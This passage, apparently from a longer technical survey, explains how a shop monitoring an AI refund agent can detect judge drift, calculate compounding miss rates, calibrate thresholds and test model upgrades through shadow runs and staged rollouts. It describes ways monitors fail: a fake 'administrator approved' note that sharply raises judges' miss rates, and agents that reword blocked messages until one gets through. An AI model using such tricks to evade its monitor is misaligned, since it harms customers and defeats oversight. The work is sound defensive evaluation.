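They propose a test of about 200 calls on selected examples to identify the kind of change that has occurred. They set its cut-offs after seeing some of the data, then tried it on OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two disagreed on 12.5% of 48 examples about which side of the threshold a proposal fell on. The result indicated that a new threshold was needed. On the larger pool, the disagreement was 33%, and recalibrating reduced it to 19%. So the small test identified the kind of change but badly understated its size. The two Mistral versions also behaved quite differently on code reviews, where the newer one could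 still tell good work from bad, so the shop would have to run its own test on refund messages.

A newer labeller isn't reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive MiniMax models as judges and found no significant difference in any of the nine tests between neighbouring releases.

Reported violations sometimes rise even though the operator has upgraded nothing. The provider may have changed the agent's model or the model of the judge that labels violations. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these two cases using anchors, a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals. Because the anchors never change, only a change in the judge can shift its scores on them.

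Li checks for a change in the judge after every score. Repeating an ordinary significance test this often produced false alarms in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and repeatedly bets that the judge has changed. If it hasn't, no betting strategy has an expected profit, so the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. This method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs, but those models differ in size, and a subtler update could take much longer to detect.

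Anchors contain messages from before the agent was upgraded, so a labeller can score perfectly on them and still miss the new agent's mistakes. People have to label a sample of the new agent's messages as well.

### How small miss rates add up

Suppose that a share *q* of the agent's steps are violations and that the labeller misses a share β of them. If the steps are independent, Ray gives the chance that at least one violation gets through in a session of *H* steps as

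1 − (1 − *q*β)ᴴ.

With *q* = 5% and β = 10%, one step in 200 is a violation that the labeller misses. Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one missed violation is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Steps in the session | At least one miss, if 5% of steps are violations | At least one miss, if 1% of steps are violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10% | 2% |
| 50 | 22% | 5% |
| 200 | 63% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 63% |

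A new model that breaks rules a fifth as often per step but runs for five times as many steps is therefore no safer per session. If 5% of steps are violations, the labeller could miss only about 0.5% of those violations for the risk in the 200-step session to fall to 5%.

Real steps aren't independent. If the labeller can't recognise one misstatement and the agent keeps repeating it, the misses cluster in a few sessions, and fewer sessions contain a miss than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that a block doesn't affect what the agent proposes next. An agent that rewords a blocked message gives the labeller another chance to be wrong. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, at least one of four attempts will get through 34% of the time.

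If the labeller misses 10% of violations, asking it three times and blocking the message if any answer is "violation" would probably still miss more than the 0.1% expected with independent errors. When Yang, Hou and Yang sampled the same judge repeatedly, its errors had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that it always made the same mistakes. Mixing judges from different companies also helped less than independence would predict.

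### A threshold calibrated on the old model's violations

Ray also describes a way to choose the threshold so that at most a share δ of sessions are unsafe. The shop collects examples of real violations, has the labeller score them, and sets the threshold so that the expected miss rate is at most δ/*H* per violation. Over *H* steps this adds up to at most δ, even if the steps are not independent and every step is a violation. The certificate therefore remains valid if a new model makes the same kinds of mistakes more often.

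The method, conformal risk control, adds one imaginary miss to allow for the limited sample. With *n* examples, the shop needs

(misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ δ/*H*.

For δ = 5% and 200 steps, the right-hand side is 0.025%. The shop would need at least 3,999 examples of violations, with no misses among them. Calibrating on whole sessions instead of single steps removes the division by *H*, so 19 suitable sessions could be enough.

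A valid threshold may still be useless because it blocks too many harmless instructions. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations, and calibrated each judge on half of the instructions. That half contained only 17 or 18 violations, too few to support a 5% limit on missed violations even for a single step, so every judge's threshold blocked everything. With a 10% limit, Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

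The certificate assumes that future violations are exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning roughly that both could have come from the same pool. A new model can break this assumption. For example, the old model's violations may be easy to spot, such as an invented 60-day refund period, while the new model's are subtler, such as a slightly wrong exception for sale items. If the labeller misses an extra share η of the new violations, the limit over *H* steps rises from δ to δ + *H*η. With δ = 5% and 200 steps, an extra miss rate of 0.1 percentage points raises it to 25%. Ray derives this formula for an attacker who alters the text the labeller reads, but it also applies to a new model. Longer sessions also weaken the certificate. A threshold set for a 5% limit over 200 steps supports only a 10% limit over 400 steps.

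Small changes in wording can greatly increase a judge's miss rate. Ray left the underlying request unchanged but added a short note claiming that an administrator had approved it. This raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges.

To recalibrate, the shop needs examples of violations by the new model, and a good model may commit very few. The shop can provoke more with difficult or misleading requests, but those violations may not resemble the ones that occur in ordinary use.

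### What a clean trial proves

At 95% confidence, confirming 99% compliance takes at least 299 clean sessions. More generally, after *n* clean runs, the shop can conclude only that the violation rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as about 1%, or ten violations a day at 1,000 sessions a day. To support a claim of "below 1 in 10,000", the shop would need about 30,000 clean runs.

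The runs must also be independent and similar to real use. Running 30 requests ten times each gives 300 runs but covers only 30 situations. When a coded gate enforces a rule, a trial like this measures only attempted violations.

### Comparing the old and new versions

In Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay*, a test of an agent can end in "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". Suppose the shop requires at least 85% of sessions to meet its standard, and 45 of 50 do. The 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the result is inconclusive. If 180 of 200 meet the standard, the lower end of the interval is just above 85% and the new model passes. A person decides when the result is inconclusive.

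Detecting a 10-point drop takes roughly 100 runs when the new model is compared with a fixed standard of 90%. If the shop must also estimate the old model's rate from a sample, Bhardwaj's formula gives about 215 runs for each version for a drop from 90% to 80%. A sequential test, which stops once the evidence is clear enough, needs roughly half as many runs on average as a fixed-size test.

AgentAssay can also compare "fingerprints", lists of numbers describing which tools an agent used, how many steps it took and what the run cost. Bhardwaj reports that this detected changes 86% of the time, against 0% for tests of task success. But nobody had introduced a fault, and the agents passed every task. Without a known change to detect, some or all of the detections could be false alarms.

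An average can also hide a serious failure. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* gives the example of a release that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but adds a 4% regression on a compliance rule. Its method tests each scenario separately and, for safety rules, requires all *k* trials to pass. That is better than averaging, but not very strict when *k* is small. An agent that breaks a rule in 5% of runs still passes five trials in a row 77% of the time. Chishti and colleagues likewise want operators to write their own measurable requirements rather than rely on the provider's benchmark scores.

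Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simpler statistic for comparing successive versions. Let g_t(*x*) be the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. The drift between two versions is

D = P(g_t(*x*) ≠ g_{t+1}(*x*)),

which is the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes. They recommend estimating it on a fixed set of requests and also testing each version on a fresh set that differs from the usual ones.

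Suppose the shop compares two versions on 400 requests and the outcome changes on 32, so D is 8%. In 28 of these, the old version refused a refund and the new one passed the case to a supervisor. In the other four, the old version asked for approval and the new one tried to pay immediately. D counts all 32 changes equally, so the shop has to look at them individually. It should also run the old version twice to see how much of the 8% is noise. Abbas and colleagues point out that D can't detect changes within an outcome type. If the new version pays $90 where the old one paid $60, both have authorised a refund, so D doesn't change. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiment.

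### What old traces can test

Stored traces work well for testing changes to the monitor. The shop can run a corrected formula, a new threshold or a new labeller over last month's sessions and compare the verdicts with known answers. The traces can also supply the old model's results for a comparison, so that only the new model has to run. But they contain only the old model's choices. AgentAssay's cheapest setting makes no new runs, so it can't test a model that hasn't produced traces yet.

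A different kind of test sends recorded requests to the new model and checks its responses. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with industrial control systems, recommends rerunning recorded faults after every update. The new model passes if a separate validator accepts its proposed actions, even if its text differs from the old answers. The tutorial also advises checking the output format, since an update is more likely to break the format than to worsen the model's reasoning.

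Recorded conversations soon lack the replies a test needs, however. If the new model asks a customer something the old one never asked, the shop needs a person or another model to play the customer. Some of the new runs also need the gate switched on, because recordings made without a gate can't show how an agent responds to blocks.

### Suspend the agent or run both models?

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for banks, describes the most cautious procedure. Its monitor converts the agent's written reasoning into vectors and measures how far recent reasoning has moved from an approved average. When the provider changes the model, the bank suspends the agent, discards the average and builds a new one. The new average requires at least 500 runs for the riskiest agents, 200 for the middle group and 50 for the rest, and people review at least 10% of the runs. The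 bank can restart the agent only after this is done, with no exceptions for the two riskier groups. Replacing the model that produces the vectors also invalidates the old average.

Discarding the baseline is right because it describes another model. The evidence for the monitor itself is weak. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested it only on artificial vectors for 17 imaginary agents, and they acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Even if all 500 runs are clean, they support only the conclusion that the violation rate is below about 0.6%, and with 50 clean runs that limit rises to about 6%.

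Suspension can also be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 500 runs could cost $2,500 to $7,500, though a simple refund conversation should cost far less. Someone has to review 50 of the runs, and staff have to handle every customer in the meantime. If the provider announces the change in advance, the shop can complete the runs and the review before it switches, so it doesn't need to suspend anything.

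The alternative, often called shadow running, is to send both models the same live requests but let only the old model's actions take effect. *Wactorz* (2026) describes software for agents connected to physical devices, in which the operator sets a rule in advance for when the new model may take over. The rule specifies a measure, the margin by which the new model must outperform the old one on it, and a minimum number of days and labelled inputs. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow running for high-risk uses in medicine and research.

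Live requests can reveal faults that prepared tests miss. In a case study of robot-like agents, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that isolated tests found 60% of the detected upgrade faults and parallel running found the other 40%. Unstable retries showed up only in parallel running. These percentages exclude faults that both methods missed.

Running the new model in parallel with the old one works less well for a conversation than for a single prediction. The new model can look up an order, but if the software withholds its refund, the model never receives the payment system's reply. The customer also answers the old model's message, not the new model's. Once the two models diverge, the rest of the new model's session is partly artificial. Parallel running can still show how often the new model first proposes an unapproved refund and supply messages for people to label, but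 it can't show how the model finishes the job or recovers from a block.

To test that, the new model has to serve some real customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a company that keeps a separate baseline for each model, runs its full set of tests before any migration, and sends new versions only 1% to 5% of traffic at first. *Persona Guardrail* follows the same sequence for changes to the monitor's rules, with a limited period of real blocking after the parallel run. If the refund shop has 1,000 sessions a day and sends 2% to the new model, the model will have handled 300 sessions after 15 days. The gate enforces R1 and R2 throughout. If 5% of those sessions contain one misstatement of the policy and the labeller misses 10% of the misstatements, one or two will reach customers during the trial.

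For an announced upgrade, parallel running followed by a small rollout is usually better than suspension. It requires extra model calls, but it keeps the service open and tests the new model on the shop's own customers. This works only while the old model is still available. If the provider has already redirected requests to a new model, the shop can let the agent continue to answer questions but have staff release each refund and check messages about the refund policy until the shop has tested the new model.
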